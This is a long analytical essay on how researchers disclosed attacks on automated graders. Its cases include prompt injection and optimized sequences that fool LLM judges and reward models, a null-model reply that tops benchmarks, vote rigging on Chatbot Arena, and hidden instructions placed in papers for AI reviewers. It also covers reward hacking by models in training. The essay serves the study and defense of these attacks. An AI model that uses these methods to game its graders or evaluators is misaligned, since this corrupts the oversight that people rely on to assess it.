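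Nobody outside ETS can check the detector exactly. Cahill and colleagues say that reproducing their results elsewhere would be "virtually impossible", because the data and the code behind the features are proprietary. Anyone with a few keywords and access to a scoring engine could check the attack, so readers have to take more on trust about the detector than about the attack. ETS later patented the method, with Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2023) as the inventors.

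Perelman called the detector "a solution in search of a problem", since no student could run BABEL in an exam room. A commentary published by NEPC, an education policy center, accused ETS of trying to "catch the people highlighting our failure" instead of improving its scoring. The criticism is partly fair. A flag keeps a BABEL essay from getting an automated score, but the scoring formula still gives credit for the same features, and a student who used them more sparingly might not trigger the flag. However, sending suspicious essays to a human grader is a real safeguard when one is available, and Cahill and colleagues proposed a score of zero when one is not.

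### Would students write such essays?

Cahill and colleagues object that BABEL is an extreme case, because no student is likely to produce such incoherent text in an exam. Perelman agrees that students couldn't use the program there, but he argues that they can learn the same habits, such as padding their essays and memorizing rare words, and that test-preparation companies already teach these habits.

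The best evidence about BABEL itself comes from ETS, where Cahill and colleagues ran their detector on 434,656 essays from real exams. The abstract reports 76 flagged essays, but the breakdown by task adds up to 90; either figure is about 0.02% of the total. Human readers had given 89 of those 90 either the lowest score or no valid score. The one example the paper prints is full of spelling mistakes, which BABEL doesn't make. The study therefore found no sign that students used BABEL in these exams, but it didn't cover homework and couldn't detect students who had borrowed only BABEL's general idea.

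Evidence that test-takers could exploit e-rater is mixed. Cahill and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Bejar and colleagues, who replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer ones. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score. Perelman objects that 5% is only about 10 words in a 200-word essay, and that BABEL went much further. He also points to a 2012 study by ETS researchers, which found that e-rater gave GRE essays from mainland China much higher scores than human readers did. The researchers suggested that coaching schools might partly explain the gap, because they have students memorize long passages that e-rater would reward. The study came out before BABEL and offered coaching as only one possible explanation, so it can't show that publicity taught anyone to cheat, but it does make it harder to argue that only a computer program would exploit e-rater's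 weaknesses.

The GRE also had a safeguard in its human readers. A person would give a BABEL essay a very low score, and the large gap from e-rater's score would send the essay to another reader. So against the real exam, BABEL was not the kind of "full chain" exploit that Project Zero worries about, though it was on the practice site, where e-rater scored alone. Milder gaming could still raise a score in the exam. In an e-mail that Carbone published, Perelman said that another person read the essay only if the two scores differed by more than 1.5 points. By that account, an essay that a person scored 3 and e-rater scored 4.4 would average 3.7 without another reading.

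Perelman's strongest argument for publicity is that secrecy is unfair to students who can't afford coaching. ETS told applicants that e-rater identifies "essay features related to writing proficiency", which gave them no practical guidance. Coached students could learn what those features were, while others would believe ETS and concentrate on critical thinking. Publishing the weakness narrows that gap, though it may do so by teaching more people to write badly.

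### What the publicity achieved

Four years after BABEL's release, ETS was still adding the detector to e-rater, and the 2016 version had come out without it. That delay is many times longer than the deadlines software companies get for fixing reported flaws. ETS had less reason to hurry because it also used human readers. A deadline might have produced the detector sooner, but it couldn't have produced software that could judge whether an essay made sense, which fixing the deeper problem would have required.

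Public exposure seems to have had more influence on whether institutions adopted automated scoring. Australia planned to use it for national writing tests by 2020 but postponed it indefinitely. The author's note to Perelman's 2020 paper says that a teachers' union honored him for his part in that decision. The note credits his wider campaign, so BABEL's own contribution is uncertain. Still, the outcome shows that published attacks can be useful even if they lead to no repairs, because an institution that doubts a grader can decide not to buy it.

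### Graders that follow instructions

A student working at home can now get a coherent essay from an LLM in seconds, so the old objection that students wouldn't submit machine-written text no longer holds for homework. In *AI-generated Essays*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) found limitations in e-rater's scoring of essays that LLMs had written or heavily influenced. Graders built on LLMs can also mistake the text they are grading for instructions, a weakness e-rater lacked.

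Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GradingAttack*, tested this on short answers, mostly to math problems. They attacked seven openly available models both with an ordinary-language instruction telling the grader to play along and with a string of characters that a computer had optimized against the model. An attack succeeded if the grader returned the grade the attackers wanted.

| Type of attack | Average success on each of five datasets |
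|---|---|
| Ordinary-language instruction | 38% to 49% |
| Machine-optimized string | 15% to 28% |

The averages hide large differences between models. The ordinary-language instruction succeeded against one model at least 98% of the time on every dataset, but against another less than 1% of the time on two of them. Li and colleagues also divided the grader's overall accuracy after each attack by its accuracy before. If the ratio is near 1, a school that checks only overall accuracy could miss the attack. The machine-optimized strings succeeded less often but, by this measure, were better hidden.

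These tests probably overstate what a student could do. The highest success rates came from adding text to the full grading prompt, but a student normally controls only the answer. In one comparison using Chinese college entrance questions, success fell from about 49% to between 15% and 30% when the researchers attached the instruction to the answer alone. The optimized strings also required access to the model's internal calculations and a lot of computing power. In four of the five datasets, LLMs stood in for the students. The vendor's old objection about realism therefore still partly holds, although even a 15% chance of success would be worth trying for a student who expects to fail.

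Li and colleagues recognized that people could misuse their methods and promised to notify education technology providers "before public release". They wrote the promise in the future tense and gave no provider or date, so it doesn't show that anyone was warned. The paper came out in February 2026 with the ordinary-language instruction printed in full and a description of how the optimized attack works, so any warning after that would have been too late.

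The team had time to warn at least OpenAI, since the paper includes a successful example on ChatGPT from August 1, 2025, about six months before the paper appeared. It's hard to say who else should have been told, because the main experiments used general-purpose models, and any number of grading products might be built on them. Withholding the instruction might not have protected those products much, because it is short and similar to the hidden instructions some authors have put in manuscripts for AI reviewers. But a promise to give notice reassures readers only if they can check it, and a sentence saying whom the team had told, and when, would have been enough.

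## Attack papers on LLM judges and reward models: from full release to gated access

*GradingAttack* promised to warn vendors but still printed its attack. Other teams that attacked LLM judges and reward models between 2024 and 2026 made different choices about release. Zheng and colleagues released everything about their null model, a program that gives every question the same irrelevant reply. Zhao and colleagues printed their contentless answers but also built a judge that rejects them. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, promised to require registration for access to their full collection of attack text. *Context Over Content* argued that keeping quiet would be riskier than publishing.

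| Paper | Measured effect | Published | Held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, October 2024 | One irrelevant reply reached an 86.5% win rate | Working text, search procedure, code and results | No part of the attack | To encourage more secure evaluation, and for transparency |
| Zhao and colleagues, July 2025 | Some judges accepted contentless answers over 80% of the time | Ten working answers, with a promise to release a hardened judge and its training data | No part of the attack | Open research and reproducibility |
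| Li and colleagues, December 2025 | Sets of short sequences fooled judges on over 90% of problems in 22 of 24 tests | Search procedure and the most effective sequences | The full pool, its classification and detailed records | "Responsible disclosure" |
| *Context Over Content*, April 2026 | One judge's detection of subtly harmful answers fell from 33.1% to 23.3% | Prompts, code and full results | The text of one overtly harmful example | Automated safety graders are already in wide use |

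Newer models have since replaced the judges in all four papers, so the figures say more about the publication choices than about today's graders.

### An irrelevant reply at the top of three benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues tested the null model on three benchmarks. Two report a win rate, and the third, MT-Bench, scores each answer from 1 to 10. The null model matched or beat the best verified model on all three.

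| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled win rate) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The lead on Arena-Hard-Auto is within the margin of error, but the other two leads are large. AlpacaEval adjusts its win rate to offset judges' bias toward long answers. The null model's reply was short, so this adjustment made the attack more effective, raising the win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

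The team had ChatGPT write dozens of replies meant to persuade the judge to give a good score, but those it tried on AlpacaEval won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful reply confused the judge about which text it was supposed to compare. A handwritten version reached a 76.8% win rate, and an automated search raised that to 86.5%. The search didn't use the benchmarks' own questions, so keeping those questions secret would not have prevented the attack.

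The paper prints the working attack text and links to the code. Its ethics statement acknowledges that the method could be misused, but justifies disclosure as a way to "foster more reliable and secure evaluation practices". The statement doesn't mention advance warning to the people who ran the benchmarks. This was one of the easier cases for coordinated disclosure, because only three benchmarks were involved and all were well known.

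A pure null model is easy to catch because anyone who opens the AlpacaEval submission will see the same text 805 times. But the attack also worked when the team combined it with real answers from GPT-3.5, pushing win rates above 90% against two openly available judges. A maintainer who screened only for identical answers would miss such a submission, so printing the attack text is riskier than it would be if the attack worked only as a null model.

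The paper also had no working repair to offer. The team tested two defenses, and neither was adequate:

- **Keeping the judge's instructions private.** The benchmark would publish only a reworded version. On one Llama 3 judge, an attack developed on reworded instructions still reached 92.1%, against 95.4% for one developed on the real instructions.
- **Filtering out unusual text.** A second language model would reject any answer that it found too improbable. The team set the limit just high enough to let through all of the reference model's answers, and the handwritten attack passed too.

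Maintainers therefore learned of the attack when potential gamers did, and they had no working fix. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions, that counts against printing the text. The paper still gave leaderboard readers good reason to distrust high scores, but reporting the measured win rates alone might have been enough to do that.

### Copying the text or rerunning the search

Publishing a search procedure can matter more than publishing the text it finds. The handwritten reply in Zheng and colleagues' paper worked well on GPT-4 but won only 2.9% and 0.4% of comparisons with two Llama 3 judges. A new search aimed at each judge raised those rates to 95.4% and 95.1%. Someone running a Llama judge who tried only the published text could have seen it fail and wrongly concluded that the judge was safe.

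Li and colleagues, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a search that needs no handpicked examples to start from. Their judges use the same yes-or-no format as Zhao and colleagues' judge. Before replying, the judge assigns a number to each option, and the difference decides the verdict:

*F* = *z*(no) − *z*(yes)

The judge rejects the answer if *F* is above zero and accepts it if *F* is below zero. The search looks for short sequences that push *F* below zero when submitted in place of an answer. It mostly finds ordinary-looking text, such as fragments of formatting, that a language model might produce anyway.

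The team tested six general-purpose judges on four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, at least one of a set of up to 70 sequences worked on more than 90% of the problems. The team scored Zhao and colleagues' ten contentless answers the same way. On average, at least one worked on 54% to 72% of problems in three of the question sets, and on 96.5% in the fourth.

This comparison favors the new search, because 70 attempts have more chances to succeed than ten. The median sequence alone worked 30.3% of the time. If ten sequences each worked on 30% of problems, independently of one another, at least one would work on 1 − 0.7¹⁰ of the problems, or about 97%. Real sequences tend to work on the same problems, so the combined rate would be lower, but it can still be far above the rate for any single sequence. A student who submits one answer should expect a success rate closer to 30%.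 The combined rate is more relevant to a model in training, which makes thousands of attempts.

Sequences found on a small judge can also work on a much larger grader of another kind. The team tested some sequences found with a Llama judge with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores answers from 1 to 5. The reward model gave 80.9% of bad answers a 4 or higher under attack, compared with 37.7% without it. This was a single test on 100 examples, but it suggests that people don't always need access to a grader to game it.

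### What the gate covers

Li and colleagues plan to restrict access to the full pool of sequences, a classification of them into nine mechanisms, and records of which problems each one worked on. The ethics statement says that these "will be released under responsible disclosure (gated registration)". The gate is only a stated intention, like the notice promised in *GradingAttack*, and the statement doesn't specify who will qualify for access or who will decide.

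The paper already contains much of what gated access would protect. It prints the search procedure, and an appendix lists the most effective sequences for each of the 24 combinations, up to ten at each length. That list matches the paper's description of the sets behind its main results. Someone trying to game a grading system can therefore copy hundreds of working sequences without registering or running any code.

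The gated material would mostly help defenders, so the team has restricted what helps them more tightly than what helps gamers. When the team retrained one vulnerable judge, ten sequences chosen to cover different mechanisms worked about as well as the full pool of 265, while ten chosen for their individual strength did much worse. The classification by mechanism is therefore especially valuable for repairing a judge, but a gamer needs only one sequence that works.

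Leaving out the appendix would have made the gate more useful, but only against some people. Searching one judge with one set of questions took about two hours on a single high-end chip, and all 24 combinations took about 50 hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, the full search would cost about $150. A company could easily rebuild the pool, but most students probably could not. So gating the examples while publishing the search might protect a school's grading software but would do little to protect a reward model or leaderboard.

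To stop the company, the team would have had to withhold the search from defenders too. That loss to defenders would be hard to justify for a search that takes few resources to run and that another security team might well reinvent.

Gated access is also poorly suited to the threat that Li and colleagues describe. They worry that a model in training will hack its reward without any outside attacker, and registration can't stop that. Anyone who trains models with an LLM judge would benefit from the full pool, and making them apply for it delays repairs to the judge.

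Still, the team had some reason for caution, because people could use the sequences too. When the researchers added them to realistic wrong solutions, one judge accepted the solutions 60% of the time on average and another 23%, though a third judge never did. A person could submit such an answer without it looking obviously empty.

### Publishing a repair with the attack

Zhao and colleagues offered defenders a hardened judge as well as a warning. They tested ten answers with no content: blanks, bare punctuation and stock phrases that introduce a solution. The table compares how often their judge and others accepted these answers on questions from a range of subjects.

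| Judge | Average over the ten answers | Most successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Earlier specialized judge | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Hardened judge (Master-RM 7B) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The team built its hardened judges, called Master-RMs, by adding 20,000 worthless answers to an existing collection of 160,000 graded ones. Each added answer was only the opening sentence of a computer-written solution, labeled as wrong. None matched any of the ten answers used in the test, so the test measured whether the judges had learned to reject this kind of answer in general.

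Most of the resistance in the table came from the original 160,000 examples, which the earlier specialized judge was also trained on. The extra data made more difference on a harder set of reasoning questions, where the earlier judge accepted one contentless answer 11.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the smaller Master-RM. The larger Master-RM did less well, accepting another of the ten contentless answers on 5.1% of those questions.

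Li and colleagues later tested the smaller Master-RM more severely, using all the sequences they had found on general-purpose judges. At least one sequence worked on between 2.3% and 9.6% of problems, depending on the questions, while Zhao and colleagues' original ten answers worked on almost none. These figures allow a very large number of attempts per problem, so any single sequence would do much worse. The repair therefore protected against more than the original ten answers, but it did not remove the weakness entirely. Li and colleagues could run this test only because Zhao and colleagues had released the model, which was at least part of what they had promised.

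A hardened judge such as Master-RM directly helps laboratories that can switch to it, but anyone running a different judge has to repeat the training. Li and colleagues note that Omni-Judge, a math judge built on Llama, had no comparable fix. Their combined sequences fooled it on 96% to 99.8% of problems in three of the four question sets. People who rent a closed model usually can't retrain it this way.

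Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving the answer and the reference solution, made the attack much less effective. Anyone who controls the prompt can try this, including users of closed models. They also warn that asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, doesn't reliably help and can make matters worse. These findings may be more useful to operators of other judges than the hardened model is. A paper that prints working attacks should put such advice where operators will see it first.

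Li and colleagues partly filled the gap by retraining two more judges on sequences from their own pool. In tests on sequences from the same model family, Omni-Judge's false positive rate fell from 99.1% to zero, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge's fell from 99.4% to 3.7%. On a third judge, for which Master-RM was already available, their method did about as well as Master-RM.

With ten well-chosen sequences, Omni-Judge accepted every correct answer and 3.99% of attacks. With five, it began to reject correct answers, and with 50, the defense failed almost completely. Someone who followed the general idea without testing the result could end up with a judge that was no safer or that rejected correct answers.

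The team then tested the hardened Qwen judge while another model was learning from its scores. Across ten training runs on math problems, false positives fell from 655 with the original judge to 42 with the hardened one. Five of the ten runs with the original judge collapsed into false positives, but none did with the hardened judge. On a second set of problems, collapsed runs fell from three to none. The abstract's claim that the hardened judge also eliminated the collapse in answer length is slightly overstated, since that collapse still occurred in two of ten runs, down from five.

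This is better evidence of a useful repair than a list of blocked phrases would be, because the model in training could look for new weaknesses. But it covers only one pairing of judge and model. Lyu and colleagues saw models move to another loophole after a rule blocked the first, so a repair that holds in one pairing could fail in another.

### A weakness in the evaluator's own prompt

The attack in *Context Over Content* changes the judge's instructions and leaves the answer unchanged. The researchers collected 1,520 answers, ranging from safe to overtly harmful, and had three judges label each one safe or unsafe. They repeated this with a sentence in the judges' instructions saying that their scores would affect what happened to the model under evaluation. Depending on the version, low scores would lead to retraining or permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to release to millions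 of users.

The paper reports the change in percentage points:

Δ*V* = percentage labeled unsafe with the sentence − percentage labeled unsafe without it

A negative value means that the judge became more lenient. The largest highlighted change came from a version of DeepSeek-R1 judging subtly harmful answers. It labeled 33.1% of them unsafe under neutral instructions, but only 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide release, a change of −9.8 points. The researchers had expected the mention of wide release to make judges stricter.

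The ethics statement justifies publication on the grounds that automated safety graders are widely used. A better argument is that a student or company submitting answers normally can't edit the judge's instructions, so the published sentences are of little use to them. The evaluator can remove any mention of consequences from those instructions without waiting for a vendor to repair the model.

Full disclosure therefore makes more sense here than it did for the null model. The people who most need the warning can act on it at once, and most people trying to game the judge gain nothing useful. The main exception is a company that grades its own models and wants a flattering result, but it already chooses the judge and the questions, so the attack gives it little extra control over the outcome. An auditor could address this by asking to see the judge's full instructions.

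The paper proposes hiding the consequences from the judge or training judges to ignore them, but it tests no defenses. Hiding them would often involve no trade-off, though it might not be enough if a judge can work out the stakes, for example by recognizing a well-known safety test. The experiment didn't examine this possibility.

Even this team described its example of the overtly harmful category, an answer containing step-by-step instructions, without printing the text. Readers lose nothing by the omission, because the example came from a public dataset and the finding doesn't depend on its wording. The same approach suits any attack paper in which a dangerous detail is only an illustration.

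### What the published details let readers check

*Context Over Content* reports that 58 of 72 results on two safety benchmarks showed no change or more leniency. But its detailed tables, which list results by judge, type of answer and set of instructions, show 56, of which 46 were more lenient and 10 were unchanged. The other 16 were stricter.

The averages are further off. The paper reports average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points across the two benchmarks, but a simple average of its detailed results gives drops of 0.3 to 2.6. The shift is still toward leniency for every judge and every version of the sentence, but the typical effect is considerably smaller than the summary suggests. That matters to an evaluator deciding whether to recheck old scores.

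The researchers also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had noticed the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal the bias. But the search terms include common words such as "consequence" and "production", which would probably appear at least occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so the search may have been faulty. Someone should be able to check this with the released code, without any dangerous material.

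Printing an exploit lets other researchers test it. Zhao et al. and Li et al. tried the same ten contentless answers on some of the same specialized judges and got conflicting results.

| Judge and questions | Zhao and colleagues, one answer | Li and colleagues, any of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| General-Verifier, competition math | 66.8% | 0.00% |
| Omni-Judge, questions from many subjects | 54.1% | 0.34% |

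The figures in the second column should be at least as high as those in the first, since they count a success by any of the ten answers. Both teams say they used each judge's own prompt format, but they may have extracted the verdict differently or counted different problems. Their results for an ordinary Qwen judge were much closer, so the conflict doesn't affect every comparison between the papers.

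The two papers reach opposite conclusions about whether General-Verifier needs repair. Because the ten answers are public, anyone running it can try them on their own installation in a few minutes.

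## Chatbot Arena: two papers on vote manipulation released in the same month

Most of the attacks described so far fool a machine with deceptive text. The website Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote, so dishonest voters can distort its ranking without fooling any judge. Two teams published papers on this kind of manipulation in January 2025. Both had warned the site's operators months earlier. One team then worked with them on defenses, while the other released its code.

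### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, opened in May 2023. A visitor types a request, gets replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor has chosen. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes the same procedure.

Software turns these votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking things compared in pairs. If one model's score is *d* points above another's, the predicted chance that a voter prefers it is

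*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them, and a model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance. The software finds the scores that best fit all the votes. A model's score therefore depends on how strong its opponents are, and a vote between two other models can change its rank.

People do the judging in Chatbot Arena and only the ranking is automated, so the ranking is no more reliable than the voters. Hiding the models' names stops honest voters from favoring a famous one and makes it harder for dishonest voters to help a chosen model. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the site reveals the names don't count.

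Chatbot Arena is easier to repair than most graders. It has one operator and one live version, like the website that Shevlane and Dafoe compare with mechanical locks. The operator also keeps the votes, so it can remove suspicious ones and recalculate the scores.

### Huang and colleagues: working with the operators

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested whether a voter could work out which model wrote an anonymous reply. Using simple statistics about the text, they could pick out a chosen model's replies with over 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models they tested. An attacker who can do this can vote only when that model appears.

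The team estimated the effect in an offline simulation with about 1.7 million real votes, so their work did not affect the live ranking. According to the abstract, changing the leaderboard takes roughly a thousand votes, but the number varied widely.

| Simulated rise | Votes | Requests sent |
|---|---|---|
| 5th place to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th place to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

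The attacker has to send far more requests than votes because the site picks models at random and rarely picks the one the attacker is targeting. This helps the operators, who can watch for unusual numbers of requests as well as unusual votes.

The paper breaks down the cost of an attack to show what each defense would change:

cost = (accounts × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + cost of identifying the model

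With no defenses, an attacker needs only one account and actions cost almost nothing, so the attack costs at most about $440, the cost of identifying the model. The real site always had some protection, so this was never the actual cost. Limiting each account's activity forces the attacker to use more accounts. At a hypothetical limit of 100 requests per account, rising from fifth place to first would take 2,060 accounts. Requiring a login raises the cost of each account, and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop bots, raise the cost of each action.

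Huang and colleagues told Chatbot Arena's operators about the attack in August 2024 and met with them regularly while developing the paper. The site already had bot protection, limits on activity and some detection of malicious users. The team published about five months after first telling the operators, longer than the 90 days Project Zero gives software vendors, but the operators were still adding CAPTCHAs and logins at the time.

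In a note in the paper, the operators say they were "not aware of any attempts" to manipulate the leaderboard. This offers limited reassurance, because the team's own tests showed that an attacker whose other votes looked like a normal user's could escape statistical detection. Adding random noise to the published scores made this imitation easier to catch, but it also made the published ranking less accurate.

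Three members of the operators' team were co-authors. They supplied the simulation platform and helped develop the defenses, help that an outside critic could hardly have gotten. But co-authorship also gave them a say in how the paper described their own site.

Huang and colleagues argue that publishing added little risk because similar work was already public, citing a December 2024 paper by Wenting Zhao, Alexander Rush and Tanya Goyal. This is a better argument than the one Shevlane and Dafoe reject, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. However, Huang and colleagues also stress that the earlier study used only 55,000 votes and fewer than five models, so their own paper gave potential gamers new information. The months of work on defenses are a stronger justification for publishing.

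### Min and colleagues: a warning, then public code

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, also contacted the operators, in September 2024. The paper doesn't describe a reply or any joint work on repairs. Four of its six authors had also worked on the null-model paper, which doesn't mention a similar warning.

Their attack also uses votes on comparisons that don't include the model being promoted. The site had more than 190 models, and each appeared in only about 1% of comparisons, so an attacker who voted only when the chosen model appeared would waste most requests. The team tested the attack on about 1.7 million historical votes. In an idealized test where the attacker knew every model's identity, 20,000 new votes raised the chosen model by about 10 places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only on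 comparisons that included it.

Min and colleagues' abstract reports that "hundreds" of new votes can improve a model's ranking, compared with about a thousand in Huang and colleagues' abstract. But the two teams count votes differently. Min and colleagues count every comparison, while Huang and colleagues count only those in which the attacker identifies the chosen model. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, moving up even one place took at least 10,000 comparisons. Min and colleagues' attack therefore has a much greater advantage in efficiency than the abstracts suggest, though its larger gains still took thousands of votes.

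Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, in which the attacker had to guess the models' identities. The average gain was about five places when the attacker had the full voting record and about three with only the public scores.

None of the defenses they tried was enough:

- **Suspending users who kept casting the same vote** removed 80% of the gain from one crude strategy, but varying the votes would avoid it.
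- **Flagging users with unusual voting patterns** caught some strategies, but a modified version mostly escaped.
- **Discarding improbable votes** still left a gain of six or seven places at the strictest setting, compared with nine or ten at the loosest.

The paper acknowledges that people could use its strategies to promote their own models, and asks other researchers to develop stronger defenses.

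### What each paper let others do

| | Huang and colleagues | Min and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Verify** | Detailed methods and results, but no mention of released code | Public code for every experiment, run on public votes |
| **Fix** | A breakdown of attack costs, and defenses developed with the operators | Three tested defenses, none of them sufficient |
| **Misuse** | A method that a skilled person could rebuild | A more efficient method, with code |

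Without code, readers can find oddities in Huang and colleagues' results but can't resolve them. The paper lists 20 changes of rank among the top five models. For 18 of them, votes are between 1.5% and 1.8% of requests, close to how often a given model would appear in random pairs drawn from 129 models. For the other two, the figure is about 5%, which may be an error.

The vote counts may also be too low. In the simulation, the attacker mistakes another model for the chosen one in 5% of the comparisons where the chosen model is absent. Since it is absent from more than 98% of comparisons, most of the attacker's votes should be mistakes, and the total should be about four times the number listed. The published counts therefore seem to leave out the mistaken votes. Including them wouldn't change the number of requests needed, but it would matter to an operator deciding how many suspicious votes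 to look for. Checking the simulation code would probably settle both questions.

Min and colleagues' code allows that kind of check. It is also less dangerous than the text of the null model, which worked as soon as someone submitted it. The code reproduces simulations, so anyone attacking the live site would still need to recognize its current models and get past its bot checks. But the code leaves them much less of the attack to design, and the team released it when they knew of no adequate defense.

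Huang and colleagues handled the repair better, and Min and colleagues made their results easier to check. A team could do both by working with the operators first and then releasing the code that calculates how votes affect ranks, but not the tools for identifying models.

### A weakness in the rules

In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described a problem with how companies used the site. They could test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, then publish only the best one's score, which involved no fake votes. Meta had tested 27 versions before its Llama 4 release. The abstract on the NeurIPS conference site refers to Meta only as "one provider".

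Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score includes some random error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s* points, the highest score among 20 equally good versions will be, on average, about 1.87 × *s* points above their true level.

LMArena's operators disputed the size of this effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The paper's simulation had suggested a gain of about 100 points, which would require *s* to be about 54 in the formula above. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that this result depends entirely on the spread the researchers chose. The operators put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and say it shrinks as new votes come in. A model with an 11-point lead wins about 52% of comparisons, compared with 64% for a model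 with a 100-point lead.

The operators' criticism of the 100-point figure seems right, but keeping the best of several scores still gives some advantage. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1069 and 1054. The operators replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference could be chance. That is true, but a company allowed to keep the higher score would still gain 15 points. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, *s* is between about 9 and 14, and the best of 20 identical versions would gain about 17 to 26 points. More votes would reduce this gain.

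Other disagreements were partly about definitions. The operators said the paper put open models' share of the site's data at 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. The paper lists 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for "open-weight" models, which anyone can download but whose makers don't release everything used to build them. The total, 38.6%, is close to the operators' figure. The operators had a stronger objection to a claimed 112% improvement from training on the site's data. Singh and colleagues measured it on a separate benchmark scored by an LLM judge, so it doesn't show how much human voters would prefer the model.

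Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the study grew out of their complaint to the operators in November 2024 that the site was showing their model too rarely. They disclosed this and shared their recommendations with the operators before publishing. The operators also had a stake, since they were defending their own rules. They said their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but they also promised to state explicitly that every company could test several versions, which suggests that the policy had not made this clear.

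Withholding details would have made little sense, because the companies best placed to exploit the rule already knew about it and people reading the leaderboard did not. Publication may have encouraged other companies to test more versions, but it also let readers judge how much to trust a new model's score.

### Protections and rules today

The operators have added several filters since the 2025 papers, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In July 2025 they strengthened their limits on repeated prompts, which remove about 10% of votes. That month they also strengthened their filter for conversations where users try to make a model reveal its identity. In September they began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. Since January 2026 they have applied the filters more consistently to all votes.

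In May 2026 Arena also began counting votes from ordinary chats that it turns into anonymous comparisons. This increases the number of votes, so a fixed number of dishonest votes should have less effect.

The operators have adopted only some of Singh and colleagues' recommendations, as Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* shows.

| Recommendation | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena gives private results only to the company |
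| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Companies may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | Arena may retire models and sets no quotas |
| Favor comparisons that most reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

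If a company tested a model privately, Arena now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release. Once testing of a public model begins, the company can't stop it or withhold the score. A company that wants a score before its model's official release must also confirm in writing that the version tested is identical to the one it will release.

The policy doesn't mention CAPTCHAs or logins, so readers can't tell from it whether the defenses planned in 2025 are in force. In an earlier version, *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, but it now promises only an unspecified "fraction of the data". Releasing every vote would let outsiders check the rankings fully, though Min and colleagues' realistic test suggests that it would also help attackers somewhat.

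The models' anonymity remains weak. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) trained a program that could tell which of two replies came from a chosen model 89% to 100% of the time. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that close rankings can also be fragile without any cheating.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues reported in November 2026 that leaderboards like Chatbot Arena are still open to manipulation through votes, prompts and the choice of models entered. Each method could raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and all three together by up to 45. The paper also proposes defenses against each. The tests added as many as 10,000 dishonest votes to a public set of about 100,000 past votes, so they don't show how many dishonest votes would get past Arena's current filters. An outsider could test that only by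 casting dishonest votes on the live site, unless Arena provided a separate copy.

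## Hidden instructions to AI reviewers: a published trick and its copies

Nobody outside Arena can say how often people have tried to rig its votes. Hidden instructions to AI reviewers are easier to study because some people who used them left the text in public files. With those files, researchers have a rare chance to test whether publicizing an attack helps people game the system.

In peer review, a journal or conference asks other researchers to judge a paper before deciding whether to accept it. Some reviewers, often against the rules, have an LLM write their review, which makes the LLM an automated grader. An author can exploit this by adding text in white or tiny type, which a person won't notice but an LLM may read as an instruction to praise the paper.

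### From one post to 18 papers

In November 2024, Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, posted on X about harsh conference reviews written by LLMs. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* quotes the post's advice to "consider hiding some extra guidance" in the paper. Techdirt's *Is Including Hidden AI Prompts In Academic Papers Gaming The Peer Review* (2025), citing a report in *Nature*, says the post compared ChatGPT's reviews of a paper with and without one extra line. The post included the line, so anyone could paste it into a paper.

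A few weeks later, Rui Ye and colleagues released a paper testing the same idea. In *Hey, Neurips and ICML*, the statistician Andrew Gelman traces the trick to these two sources and says both were meant to expose the weakness, not to cheat.

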